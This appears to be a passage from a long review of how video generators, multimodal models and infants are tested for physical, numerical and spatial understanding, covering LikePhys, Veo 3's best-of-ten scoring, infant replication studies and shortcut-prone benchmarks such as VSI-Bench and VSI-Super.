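Of the 12 generators tested, HunyuanVideo made the fewest mistakes, on 43.6% of pairs, and AnimateDiff made the most, on 60.8%. Larger models and models given more frames generally did better. The 12 generators are older than the models in the audit.

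Some of the results behind these averages are very lopsided. For waving cloth, eight of the 12 generators preferred the impossible video at least 77% of the time. A model with no knowledge of cloth should be near 50%, so something in the impossible videos must have made them easier to predict, as Yuan and colleagues also suggest. The videos in a pair look alike but can differ in how complicated their motion is, because LikePhys doesn't balance beginnings and endings as IntPhys does.

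### Likelihood and footage from the same generators

Yuan and colleagues also had the generators make videos of the 12 scenarios, 120 per model, and people rated how well each video followed physical laws. They compared the models' ranking by these ratings with their ranking by likelihood, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

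| Scenario | Range of mistakes across models | Agreement with ratings of footage (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Object hitting a pyramid | 19–84% | 0.56 |
| Water from a faucet | 32–62% | 0.51 |
| Waving cloth | 23–84% | 0.00 |
| Falling droplet | 15–63% | −0.09 |
| All 12 scenarios | 44–61% | 0.44 |

An overall τ of 0.44 means the two methods agree on which model is better in about 72% of model pairs. This is moderate agreement, and with only 12 models it is barely distinguishable from chance. For waving cloth and falling droplets, likelihood scores differed widely between models but did not predict which models' footage people would find more plausible.

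One reason could be that a generator has information it fails to use when producing a video, like the language models whose probabilities were better than their answers. The effect of wording fits this idea. Changing the description barely changed likelihood scores in the four scenarios where Yuan and colleagues tried it, but it doubled Sora 2's score for footage. However, the likelihood test may instead measure something other than physics, as the cloth results suggest. The modest overall agreement is compatible with both explanations.

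Newer generators might be better at everything, which could also produce some agreement. The likelihood scores had almost no correlation with automatic ratings of how attractive the videos looked (−0.05), which is evidence against this explanation. But if each model counts as one data point, that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a correlation of 0.5 in either direction.

We can't extend the comparison to the best-known commercial generators, because LikePhys needs a model's noise predictions, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't provide. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) also reports footage scores, with Physics-IQ scores of 18.9 for Wan 2.1 and 19.9 for CogVideoX-5B. LikePhys ranks them in the opposite order, with mistakes on 43.8% of pairs for Wan 2.1 and 49.8% for CogVideoX-5B. But the three overlap values that *GEOPHYS* reports for each of these generators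 are identical to three decimal places, and a third generator has the same values. Different generators would very rarely match so closely, so this is probably an error, and the disagreement deserves little weight.

### The zero-shot claim and best-of-ten scoring

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a much more optimistic case based on Google's Veo 3. "Zero-shot" means that the model performs a task from instructions alone, without being trained for it. The researchers gave Veo 3 a starting image and a text instruction for each of 62 varied tasks and generated 12 videos per task. The researchers themselves judged whether each video succeeded. They take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near 100% as a sign that it is reliable.

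The physics results were mixed. Veo 3 made a rock sink in 83% of videos and a bottle cap float in 58%, or seven out of 12. With so few videos, the true rate for the bottle cap could be from about 28% to 85%. A rolling glass sphere correctly showed the room upside down in 92% of videos. But a falling glass landed without breaking and then righted itself, and a golf ball went through the neck of a vase that was too narrow for it.

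The success rate also depends on what counts as success. When asked to show a person getting a walnut out of an aquarium, Veo 3 showed the person retrieving it with a tool in 11 of 12 videos, but the tool passed through the glass in 10 of those 11. The success rate is 92% if the criterion is tool use alone and 8% if it also includes solidity.

For most of seven further tasks, the team generated ten videos per image and reported the best result. None of these seven tested physics. In one, the model had to line up the animals in a picture, and the picture counted as solved if any of the ten videos ended with the right number. Veo 3 solved 93%. There were between one and nine animals, so a random guess is right one time in nine. The chance that at least one of ten guesses is right is

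1 − (1 − 1/9)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.31 = 0.69

Guessing would therefore score 69%. Wiedemer and colleagues include this baseline, and Veo 2, the previous version, did about as well as guessing. The same formula shows how much ten attempts can raise other success rates:

| | One attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among nine numbers | 11% | 69% |
| Guessing among three options | 33% | 98% |
| Right 14% of the time on every image | 14% | 78% |
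| Right 23% of the time on every image | 23% | 93% |

Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts. A model that succeeds on only 14% of attempts could do this if its attempts were independent and every maze were equally hard for it. If some mazes are much easier for it than others, its average success rate per attempt could be higher, up to 78% if it always solved some mazes and never solved the rest. The result is still impressive, because random movement would almost never reach the goal without crossing a wall, and Veo 2 solved only 14% of the mazes within ten attempts. But anyone using the model would need a way to tell which attempt was right. A program can check a maze for crossed walls, but checking a prediction about an unfamiliar physical event requires knowing what would happen.

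Taking the majority answer from several attempts can reveal errors that best-of-ten scoring hides. On picture puzzles with three options, Veo 3 scored below chance when it had to reflect or rotate an object. It usually turned the object the wrong way, so its majority answer was wrong more consistently as the number of attempts increased. Best-of-ten scoring could have given the same videos an almost perfect score.

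Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their scores are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, since better instructions might improve them. On one symmetry task, success on the first attempt ranged from 4% to 68% depending on how the instructions were worded. But counting the best of ten attempts raises the scores. A language model also rewrites Veo 3's instructions and may have solved some tasks itself. To check this, the team gave three of the tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not reliably solve them from the image alone. The results are good evidence that Veo 3 can sometimes produce the right footage, but much weaker evidence that it expects the right outcome.

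### Smoothness as a sign of plausibility

*GEOPHYS* introduces a measure that doesn't use a video model at all. Internò and colleagues give each frame to an image encoder, a network trained only on still images, which converts the frame into a list of numbers. They then measure how smoothly those numbers change over time. One of their five measures is acceleration, the size of

z(t+2) − 2z(t+1) + z(t)

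where z(t) is the encoder's output for frame t. If the output were a single number that went 1, 2, 3, 4, the acceleration would be zero throughout. If it went 1, 2, 5, 6, the acceleration would be 2 and then −2. In each pair, the method labels the less smooth video as impossible.

Single encoders were right on 78 to 81% of LikePhys pairs, far more than any video generator. All four encoders identified every impossible video of a sliding block or an object hitting a pyramid. Internò and colleagues don't claim the encoders understand physics, so these results are better seen as a warning about LikePhys. Many of its impossible videos are evidently less smooth than the possible ones, and a model could score well by detecting only this difference. The generators don't seem to rely on this cue, since three of them got more than 80% of the pyramid pairs wrong.

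One encoder's signal followed the number of objects in view. Compared with the possible video, the signal was higher when one object went behind a screen and two came out, and lower when two went in and one came out. A rule that treats a higher signal as a violation would get the second case wrong. The encoder's signal also fell almost to zero while the objects were hidden, whereas in people, a brain signal linked to keeping objects in memory stayed high.

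The accuracies of 98.3% on LikePhys and 93.3% on IntPhys 2 come from combining four encoders and, according to Internò and colleagues, following whichever is most confident. Individually, the encoders were right only 59 to 62% of the time on IntPhys 2, so the jump to 93% is surprising. If a pair counted as correct whenever any of the four was right, four encoders guessing at random would score 94%. The individual figures are also doubtful. The best encoder has an overall accuracy of 61.7%, but a breakdown by difficulty gives it 50 to 53% at every level, which can't average to 61.7%. Until someone explains these figures, the IntPhys 2 result is weak evidence that the method can detect violations.

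The measure may be more useful for choosing among generated videos. Internò and colleagues used the generator MAGI-1 to produce 16 continuations of each Physics-IQ experiment from three seconds of video.

| How the continuation was chosen | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|
| No selection | 50.0 |
| V-JEPA 2's prediction error | 62.3 |
| Smoothness (GEOPHYS) | 64.5 |
| Comparison with the real outcome | 72.9 |

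The generator is the same in every row, so selection alone can add almost 23 points when it uses the real outcome, as best-of-ten scoring does. Selecting by smoothness achieved more than half of that gain without using the outcome, which makes it a practical way to get better footage.

Some of the gain may come from avoiding unnecessary movement. An automatic measure of motion in the videos fell from 0.096 without selection to 0.040 with GEOPHYS, below the 0.066 of the continuations closest to the real outcome. The method therefore seems to favor videos with little motion somewhat too strongly, and the audit showed how much a still camera raises Physics-IQ scores. When the same generator started from a single image, it scored only 38.6 with GEOPHYS selection. One image can't show how fast a ball is rolling, so at least some of the difference between 38.6 and 64.5 probably comes from missing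 information about the scene rather than a poorer grasp of physics.

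## Infant findings retested in larger samples

Psychologists have begun to repeat well-known infant studies, often with more infants, and to register their hypotheses and analyses in advance so that they can't adjust them after seeing the data. Most infant experiments are small enough for chance to affect the results, and publishing only the ones that worked would make infants' abilities look more reliable than they are. Reporting only the best of ten videos likewise makes a video generator look more reliable than it is.

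### Mental rotation

Mental rotation is the ability to imagine how an object would look if it were turned. Lauer, Udelson and colleagues (2015), in *An early sex difference in the relation between mental rotation and object preference*, tested it in 56 infants aged 6 to 13 months. Two streams of pictures ran side by side on a screen. In each, a block like a Tetris piece appeared for half a second, vanished for 0.3 seconds and came back at a different angle. One stream always showed the same block. In the other, every third picture showed the block's mirror image, which can't be turned within the picture to match the original.

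In this kind of task, infants tend to look more at the stream with more change if they can detect the change. The 56 infants tested spent 55% of their looking time on the mirror stream, and 47 of them favored it.

Beckner, Voss and colleagues, in *An Investigation of Mental Rotation in Infancy Using Change Detection*, repeated the experiment with 59 infants in a laboratory, using pictures recreated to match the originals. They then tested another 107 infants online at home, with shorter trials. In half of those trials the block turned in steady steps of 14 degrees, which should have made the mirror image easier to spot. The laboratory group spent 50% of their looking time on the mirror stream. The online group spent 49% with steady turns and 52% with irregular ones, and neither figure differed significantly from 50%.

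A small sample is not a good explanation for this failure. The 95% interval around the laboratory result runs from about 48% to 52%, and if the true preference were 55%, a study of 59 infants would have detected it more than 99% of the time. The infants were also attentive, watching for about 31 seconds of each one-minute trial, compared with about 25 seconds in 2015.

Chance is a poor explanation for the original 2015 result. If infants had no preference, a preference as consistent as the one found then would appear in fewer than one in a million experiments. Either some difference between the studies affected the results, or one of the studies contains an undiscovered error. Beckner and colleagues seated infants 100 cm from the screen instead of 70 cm, but they enlarged the pictures to compensate and doubt that distance was the cause. Until someone finds the cause, this task isn't a dependable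 measure of mental rotation.

According to Beckner and colleagues, habituation and violation-of-expectation studies of mental rotation have been more consistent. Johnson and Moore (2020), in *Spatial thinking in infancy*, still describe the field's results as conflicting, although they tentatively conclude that infants may have the ability at three months.

One problem is that some of these studies could succeed in more than one way. As Moore, Moore and Johnson (2024) explain in *Minding the gap*, researchers who habituated infants to a turning object took longer looking at either that object or its mirror image as evidence of recognition. This is defensible, since infants sometimes prefer what is familiar and sometimes what is new. But several studies also reported the effect only in boys. Suppose researchers test boys and girls separately and accept a preference in either direction. If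 infants can't rotate anything, at least one group will still show a significant preference in

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

of studies. The figure would be about 5% if only longer looking at the mirror image counted.

### Helpers and hinderers

The fullest sequence of tests concerns social judgment. As with the rotating screen, psychologists disagreed about which feature of the event infants had noticed. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom began the sequence with *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Infants watched a wooden climber with plastic eyes try to get up a hill and fail. In one event a helper pushed it up from below, and in the other a hinderer pushed it down from above. The experimenters then held out both characters, and nearly all the infants reached for the helper. When the climber was a plain block that never moved by itself, infants chose the character that pushed it up as often as the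 one that pushed it down.

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association*, noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper's push, but never after the hinderer's. Infants might simply have liked the bouncing, so the team tested this by changing when the climber bounced.

| Study | Version | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) | Six-month-olds | 12 of 12 |
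| | Ten-month-olds | 14 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues (2012) | Bounce after helping | 12 of 16 |
| | Bounce after hindering | 4 of 16 |
| | Bounce after both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin (2015) | Videos from 2007 | 20 of 24 |
| | Videos from Scarf and colleagues | 9 of 24 |
| | Eyes fixed uphill, no bounce | 19 of 25 |
| | Eyes loose, bounce after helping | 12 of 25 |

Each of Scarf's groups is weak evidence on its own, since 12 of 16 is significant only on a one-tailed test (p = .038). The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because the number of infants who chose the helper fell from 12 to 4 when the bounce was moved from the helper's event to the hinderer's. A difference that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

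In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) replied that Scarf's climber did not seem to want to reach the top, so infants may not have seen the helper's pushes as help. Its loose pupils often pointed downhill, whereas the climber's eyes in the 2007 events always pointed uphill. It also didn't slow down as if struggling, and it kept rising between the helper's pushes.

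When Hamlin showed infants both sets of videos, they preferred the helper only in the 2007 set, even though the climber in both sets bounced after being helped. Bouncing was therefore not enough to produce the preference. New videos then separated the bounce from the direction of the eyes, and infants preferred the helper when the eyes pointed uphill and there was no bounce. That supports the social account, but the difference between the two new versions was only just significant (p = .04). Hamlin also excluded 53 of the 151 infants in the two experiments, about half of them for fussiness.

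Scarf's own result also replicated poorly. In the version where the climber bounced at the top, 12 of 16 infants chose the helper after a live puppet show, but only 9 of 24 did after watching Scarf's recordings of that version. None of the groups in the table had more than 25 infants.

ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories on six continents, then ran a much larger test. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2024) reports that 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants and obtained usable data from 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Only 49.3% chose the helper. In a control version with an inanimate object, 55.9% chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other.

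Even if only half of the 567 infants saw the version with the climber, the 95% interval would run from about 43% to 55%. That range is consistent with a slight preference, but it is far below the 83% of infants who chose the helper when Hamlin showed the 2007 videos. The control result also gives little support to the idea that infants like whoever pushes things upward.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, recounts this sequence in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and complains that AI researchers rarely test each other's claims this way. Such tests would be easier in AI than in psychology, because anyone with a copy of a model can rerun it on the same videos and then change one feature at a time.

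### How small samples inflate an effect

With 16 infants, at least 12 must choose the predicted character for the result to be significant on a one-tailed test. Suppose many laboratories run the same experiment with 16 infants each, and journals publish only the significant results.

| True share who prefer the helper | Experiments that reach 12 of 16 | Average share in those experiments |
|---|---|---|
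| 50% (no preference) | 4% | 77% |
| 60% | 17% | 78% |
| 75% | 63% | 82% |

Someone who read only the journals would see nearly the same figure whether infants had a modest preference or none. A true preference of 60% would appear there as 78%, because an experiment this small gets a significant result only when it overstates the preference. With 300 infants, an observed preference of 55% would be significant. About 97% of experiments would then detect a true preference of 60%, and the published average would be close to 60%.

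The first ManyBabies project suggests how much publication bias can inflate a real effect. *Quantifying Sources of Variability in Infancy Research* (2020) tested whether infants prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies. Across 67 laboratories and 2,329 infants, it found a preference with a standardized effect of 0.35, compared with an average of 0.67 in earlier studies. Publication bias may not explain the whole difference, because the laboratories all used the same recordings, which may have been less appealing than the best of the earlier ones. Still, the drop is consistent with the pooled analysis of 76 looking-time studies, where one correction for publication bias reduced the effect by about 40%.

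### What a failed replication can mean

A replication can fail even if the original finding was correct. If 60% of infants prefer the helper, an experiment with 24 infants has only a 19% chance of finding a significant preference on a one-tailed test. A reader who counted successful and failed replications of that size would wrongly conclude that infants have no preference. The ManyBabies result, with its larger sample, is therefore much stronger evidence than *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers*, an earlier attempt with a single age group that also found no preference.

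Alternatively, the new experiment may have changed something important, as Hamlin argued about the climber's eyes. Hamlin tested that explanation, as a defender of the original finding should. But if loose pupils are enough to remove the preference, infants' ability to judge helpers depends on very particular cues, and the original claim about social evaluation in the first year becomes much narrower.

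The infants may differ between the original studies and the replications. The 15-month-olds in the earlier replication were older than the infants tested in 2007, and babies in different countries see different things at home. Beckner and colleagues couldn't compare their families with those in the 2015 paper on mental rotation because that paper doesn't describe them. In their own samples, most mothers had a four-year degree. A project with many laboratories can better detect such differences, because results would vary between laboratories by more than chance if the effect existed only in some populations.

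The remaining explanation is that the original result was wrong. For the helper study this now seems fairly likely, at least for a preference as large as the one first reported. But Hamlin found the preference again twice in 2015, with experimenters who didn't know which character was the helper and parents who closed their eyes. Those precautions rule out the most obvious Clever Hans cue. Perhaps Hamlin's laboratory did something right that the 37 others didn't, or perhaps it found the preference by chance more than once. The large study makes the first possibility less plausible but can't exclude it.

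### Adding and subtracting hidden dolls

By contrast, another famous finding has been replicated many times, but researchers don't agree about what it means. In 1992, Karen Wynn showed four- to five-month-old infants a doll on a stage, hid it with a screen, and put a second doll behind the screen. The infants looked longer when the screen dropped to show one doll than when it showed two. When the event began with two dolls and a hand took one away, they looked longer at two. Wynn concluded that infants can add and subtract small numbers.

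Although the same two outcomes appear in both problems, the design is not fully balanced, because the wrong answer is always the number of dolls that the infant saw at the start, one in the first problem and two in the second. Cohen and Marks (2002) proposed that infants prefer both a familiar number of dolls and a larger number.

| Problem | Impossible outcome | Prefers the familiar number | Prefers more dolls |
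|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 1 or 2 | One doll | Looks longer at impossible | Looks longer at possible |
| 2 − 1 = 1 or 2 | Two dolls | Looks longer at impossible | Looks longer at impossible |
| 1 + 1 = 2 or 3 | Three dolls | No difference | Looks longer at impossible |

Together the two preferences can reproduce Wynn's results in all three problems, but only if the preference for the familiar number is stronger, because the two conflict in the first problem. To test their account, Cohen and Marks showed infants outcomes of zero, one, two and three dolls. In some experiments they left out the addition or subtraction. Infants who had started with one doll still looked longer at one than at two, and those who had started with two looked longer at two than at one.

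Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, calls Cohen and Marks's study a strong challenge to Wynn's original result but not yet an explanation of it. Wynn's infants saw only two outcomes, while Cohen and Marks's saw four, which may have overloaded them and led them to respond simply to what was familiar. Carey proposes running the standard experiment with and without the addition, keeping everything else the same. If infants look longer at one doll in both versions, Cohen and Marks are right.

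Carey also describes experiments that familiarity can't easily explain. In one from 1995, four-month-olds watched an object go behind one screen and come out from behind another. In one version the object crossed the gap between the screens, while in the other nothing appeared in the gap, so there had to be two objects. Infants saw only one object at a time, so a preference for the familiar number should have made them look longer at one object in both versions when the screens were removed. They did so only in the version that required two objects.

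Slightly older infants passed Wynn's test with solid objects but failed it with piles of sand or blocks that looked identical to those objects when at rest. Familiarity was the same in both cases. In a test that didn't depend on looking time, infants aged 10 to 12 months watched an experimenter put crackers into two buckets. They chose the bucket with two crackers over the one with one, and three over two.

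Infants who chose three crackers over two couldn't choose between one and four. That would be odd if they were comparing numbers, because four and one are further apart than three and two. Carey proposes that infants keep a separate mental record of each hidden object and can hold about three. If so, Wynn's infants remembered two individual dolls and noticed that one was missing, which requires object permanence but not arithmetic. Wynn's experiment would then be better evidence of infants' intuitive physics than of their understanding of numbers.

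In a commentary published alongside Carey's, Kelly Mix sides with Cohen and Marks. Mix also argues more broadly that small changes in timing or displays can shift infants between preferring the familiar and preferring the new, so researchers who adjust a procedure until it gives a significant result may be shifting that preference without realizing it.

Christodoulou, Lac and Moore later pooled 26 samples with 550 infants in *Babies and Math* (2017). Infants looked longer at the wrong answer, with a standardized effect of 0.34, and the effect seemed likely to remain after correction for some publication bias. This makes it hard to dismiss Wynn's result as a fluke. But a preference for the familiar number in every sample would also affect the average, so pooling can't distinguish between the explanations of Wynn, Carey, and Cohen and Marks.

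### When infants switch from familiar to new

The familiarity explanations of the hidden dolls and the rotating screen rely on Hunter and Ames's account, in which infants prefer a familiar sight until they have finished learning it. *ManyBabies 5* tests that account directly. The team planned to recruit at least 1,280 infants aged 3 to 15 months, with about 40 laboratories testing 32 each.

Each infant sees up to 12 unfamiliar pictures of either invented creatures or repeating geometric patterns. Where the laboratory's equipment allows, each picture stays on until the infant has looked at it for a set time, so that infants differ less in how much they have taken in. The picture then appears beside a new one. The team predicts a stronger preference for the new picture after longer exposure, in older infants and for simpler pictures, such as creatures with one body part attached instead of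 four.

The results of *ManyBabies 5* don't seem to be out yet. Data collection was due to finish in June 2024, but Lancaster University's page for the project lists the university's part as running from May 2025 to August 2026.

All three predictions could be confirmed without supporting the critics of Wynn and Baillargeon. Infants might begin with no preference and gradually come to prefer the new picture, without ever preferring the old one. A smaller study suggests this pattern. According to a review of *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults*, its participants preferred novelty after long exposure but showed no preference for the familiar after short exposure. To explain longer looking at one doll or at a 180° turn, the critics need evidence that infants look longer at what they have already seen. Even if infants did so with pictures of invented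 creatures, the preference might appear earlier or later than it would with a moving screen.

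## Spatial questions that models can answer without using the video

An infant who prefers a familiar number of dolls could produce Wynn's result without doing any arithmetic. Similarly, when one answer to a test's video questions is much more common than the others, a multimodal model can score well by giving that answer and ignoring the video. Researchers have found this problem in some of the best-known tests of whether AI models understand the layout of a space.

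### What VSI-Bench asks

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about 288 videos of real rooms. The videos come from collections of 3D scans that record the objects' positions and sizes, so a program could fill in question templates and work out the answers. People had to write only the route questions.

| Question type | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
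| Object count | How many chairs are in this room? | Number |
| Object size | How long is the dishwasher's longest side, in centimeters? | Number |
| Absolute distance | How far is the keyboard from the TV, in meters? | Number |
| Room size | How large is this room, in square meters? | Number |
| Relative distance | Which of these four objects is closest to the stove? | Choice |
| Relative direction | If I stand by the stove facing the sofa, is the TV to my left or right? | Choice |
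| Route plan | Which turns are missing from this route from the bed to the toilet? | Choice |
| Appearance order | In what order do these four objects first appear? | Choice |

The multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong. For numbers, the scoring program calculates

relative error = |answer − truth| ÷ truth

and compares it with ten thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05. The score is the share of thresholds that the error falls below. If a dishwasher is 90 cm tall and the model answers 99, the error is 0.10, which is below eight of the ten thresholds, so the answer scores 80%.

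People averaged 79% on a subset of 400 questions, 33 points above the best model at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored between 94% and 100% on questions about counts, layout, routes and order, but their lead was much smaller on questions about measurements.

To check whether models needed the videos, Yang and colleagues gave six of the strongest models only the questions. These "blind" models generally did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer, and the team concluded that the video was essential. But on object size, the blind models did much better than the rule, probably because language models have learned the rough sizes of objects such as refrigerators. Another blind model, LongVILA-8B, scored 47.5% on counting because it often answered "2".

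### Why answering "2" works

More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are 2, as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. The benchmark leaves out objects that appear only once, so 2 is the smallest possible answer.

Suppose a test has 100 counting questions. The true count is 2 in 55 of them, 3 in 20, 4 in 15 and 5 in 10. A model that always answers 2 gets full marks on the first 55. When the true count is 3, its relative error is 0.33, which is below four of the ten thresholds, so it gets 40%. It gets nothing when the true count is 4 or 5, so its overall score is (55 + 20 × 0.4) ÷ 100 = 63%.

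A second model uses the videos and counts correctly half the time. Otherwise it counts one object too many, whatever the true number. Answering 3 when the true count is 2 gives an error of 0.50, which isn't below any threshold, so the model's most common mistake scores zero. Its overall score is 61%, slightly lower than that of the model that doesn't use the videos.

Now suppose that the tester removes 40 of the 55 questions whose answer is 2.

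| Model | All 100 questions | Remaining 60 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 2 | 63% | 38% |
| Always answers 3 | 30% | 49% |
| Watches and is right half the time | 61% | 68% |

The model that uses the video now has a clear lead, though the model itself hasn't changed. Guessing 3 is also more likely to be right than before, so removing questions can weaken one shortcut and strengthen another.

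### Training a model on the test

Blind tests like the one above measure what a model can answer from what it already knows. They don't show what it could learn from regularities in the questions and answers, so Brown and colleagues, three of whom had helped build VSI-Bench, trained a model to find out. They split the questions into five parts, trained the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four parts, and tested it on the fifth. They did this five times, testing on a different part each time, so every question had a score from a model that had not trained on it. None of these models saw any images or video.

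| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (questions requiring specialist knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

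A blind model could learn much more from VSI-Bench than from MMStar, even though the untrained model scored about the same on both. A simple blind test would have missed this difference. Some VSI-Bench questions are about the same room, so one could have revealed the answer to another, but keeping each room's questions together only reduced the gain to 17.0 points.

A small gain doesn't mean that a test requires vision. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions right without the images. It presumably relied on knowledge from its original training, which this method is not designed to detect.

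The regularities are easy to see. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that include one. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model that always answers 90 cm will usually be within 5% and get full marks. A simple statistical model that used little more than the average size of each kind of object scored 61.4% on the size questions.

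Developers don't normally train models on the other test answers, so the 17.9 points measure a weakness in the benchmark, not how much any particular model exploits it. But developers often train models on questions made from the same templates and similar rooms, which have the same regularities. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

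A model that can answer from the text when it has no video won't necessarily do so when it has one, so that comparison doesn't show that the model learned almost nothing about space. To tell whether the model still relies on the text when it has the video, the test needs questions on which the text is less help.

### Removing the easy questions

Brown and colleagues made VSI-Bench-Debiased, a reduced version of VSI-Bench, by writing filters for each type of question. One filter, for example, uses how close an object is to the average size for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

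| Model | Original, with video | Original, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| The same model after extra training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 | 46.9 | 58.3 | 32.3 |

Removing questions that are easy to guess is bound to lower the scores models get without video, so the gap between scores with and without video is more informative. For the model with extra training, this gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When the team instead removed 54% of the questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4 points on average.

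The reduced test also measures the effect of the extra training more fairly. On these questions, training raised the score by 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without, so the model learned to get more from the video. This improvement was almost invisible on the original test.

Cambrian-S, a model trained specifically on spatial questions, scored 46.9% on the original test without any video, while GPT-4o scored 34.0% with video. Cambrian-S does also use the video, since it scored much higher with it than without it on the debiased questions. But a ranking based on the original scores would exaggerate its lead over models that had not trained on similar questions.

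The team also tried an automatic method that scores every question by how well a blind model can answer it, removes the batch the model answers best, then retrains the model, because the removal changes which answers are predictable. When this method removed the same share of VSI-Bench questions as the handwritten filters, it widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, less than the filters did. The choice of blind model also affects which questions are removed. Of the 200 questions the language model picked, only 68 were among the 1,000 picked by the simpler statistical model, compared with about 39 expected by chance.

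The debiased version also has problems. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones, so the original and debiased versions test different mixes of abilities. Brown and colleagues also did not repeat the audit on the remaining questions, where new shortcuts may have appeared, as "3" did in the invented example.

It is not always clear what should count as a shortcut. Yang and colleagues include knowing the usual size of things in spatial reasoning, since people who know that a drink can is about 12 cm tall can use it to judge the objects around it. A model that combines such knowledge with the video is reasoning sensibly, and a test that keeps only unusually large and small objects would penalize it. The knowledge is a problem only when it lets the model answer without the video and testers still treat the score as a measure of what the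 model saw.

### The dispute over VSI-Super

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cambrian-S*, tried to make a test that would be harder to pass without tracking a space. They use the term "spatial supersensing" for building and updating an internal model of the 3D world from continuous video. Their benchmark, VSI-Super, has two tasks, both using long videos made by joining tours of different rooms.

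In the recall task, an image editor has inserted an unusual object, such as a teddy bear, at four places in the video. The model has to choose from four options the order in which the object appeared in those places. In the counting task, it has to say how many objects of one kind there are across all the rooms. On hour-long videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.5% on recall and 10.9% on counting. Its counts stayed small no matter how many objects there were.

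Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, solved the recall task with a method called NoSense. It uses SigLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. NoSense takes one frame per second and keeps the four that best match the name of the object. It then compares those frames with the names of the four places and chooses the option that fits best. If the frames look most like a bed, a sink, a floor and a bathtub, in that order, it picks that sequence.

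NoSense scored 98.3% on 10-minute videos, 96.7% on hour-long ones and about 95% on four-hour ones. Cambrian-S scored 40.0% on the hour-long videos. NoSense has no map of the rooms and doesn't track anything from one frame to the next. The only information about time it uses is the order of the four frames.

The Cambrian-S paper reports checks for shortcuts, but they couldn't have found this one. One check gave a model a single frame, which can't show four places. Another used captions of 32 frames, but in a four-hour video that means one frame every seven and a half minutes, so the captions would usually miss the teddy bear.

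Udandarao and colleagues sent their findings to the team before publishing them, and included its reply. The team accepted that the experiments were sound but disagreed that NoSense makes the recall task unsuitable. It compared the task to testing a language model's memory by hiding a sentence in a long document, which can still be a useful test even though a search command would find the sentence at once. The team also said it had intended models to watch the video before learning what to look for, as people do when they remember something they had no reason to note, and admitted that its paper had not made this clear.

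NoSense breaks that rule because it uses the object's name to decide which frames to keep. But enforcing the rule alone wouldn't stop it. SigLIP converts each frame into a list of numbers without the question, so a modified NoSense could store the lists for all 14,400 seconds of a four-hour video, search them once it received the question, and choose the same four frames. The test would also need to limit how much a system can store.

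The comparison with a search command is a fair reason to take low scores seriously, since a model that gets 41.5% on the recall task has failed to find and order four pictures. But high scores no longer show that a system has kept track of a space. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that Cambrian-S gets much of its recall score by finding a few distinctive frames, though NoSense's success can't establish how Cambrian-S works.

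The evidence about the counting task is more direct. Cambrian-S counts objects using prediction error, the same kind of quantity as the surprise score. When the error is high, it assumes a new room has begun, records its count and starts again from zero. It adds up the counts at the end. This works if the video never returns to a room, as is the case in VSI-Super.

The critics added copies of each 10-minute video to the end of it, which left the true number of objects unchanged. With two extra copies, Cambrian-S's score fell from 42.0% to 3.6%, and with five it fell to zero. Length was not the reason, because longer videos of new rooms had not caused such a drop.

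The fall to zero is partly due to the scoring formula. An answer 50% too high scores zero, so a system that counted perfectly but recounted the objects in each copy would score zero after one extra copy. The model's counts are better evidence. They rose almost in proportion to the number of copies, which shows that it was counting the same objects repeatedly. The Cambrian-S team replied that it knew about this limitation and had left out repeated rooms because they make a general solution much harder to find. It said the next version should probably include them.

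*Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (2026) reports that current multimodal models do poorly on VSI-SUPER-WILD, a newer test with more natural video. When asked to recognize a place from a new viewpoint, the models tend to match the 2D appearance of individual frames, much as NoSense does.

### Requiring both answers in a pair

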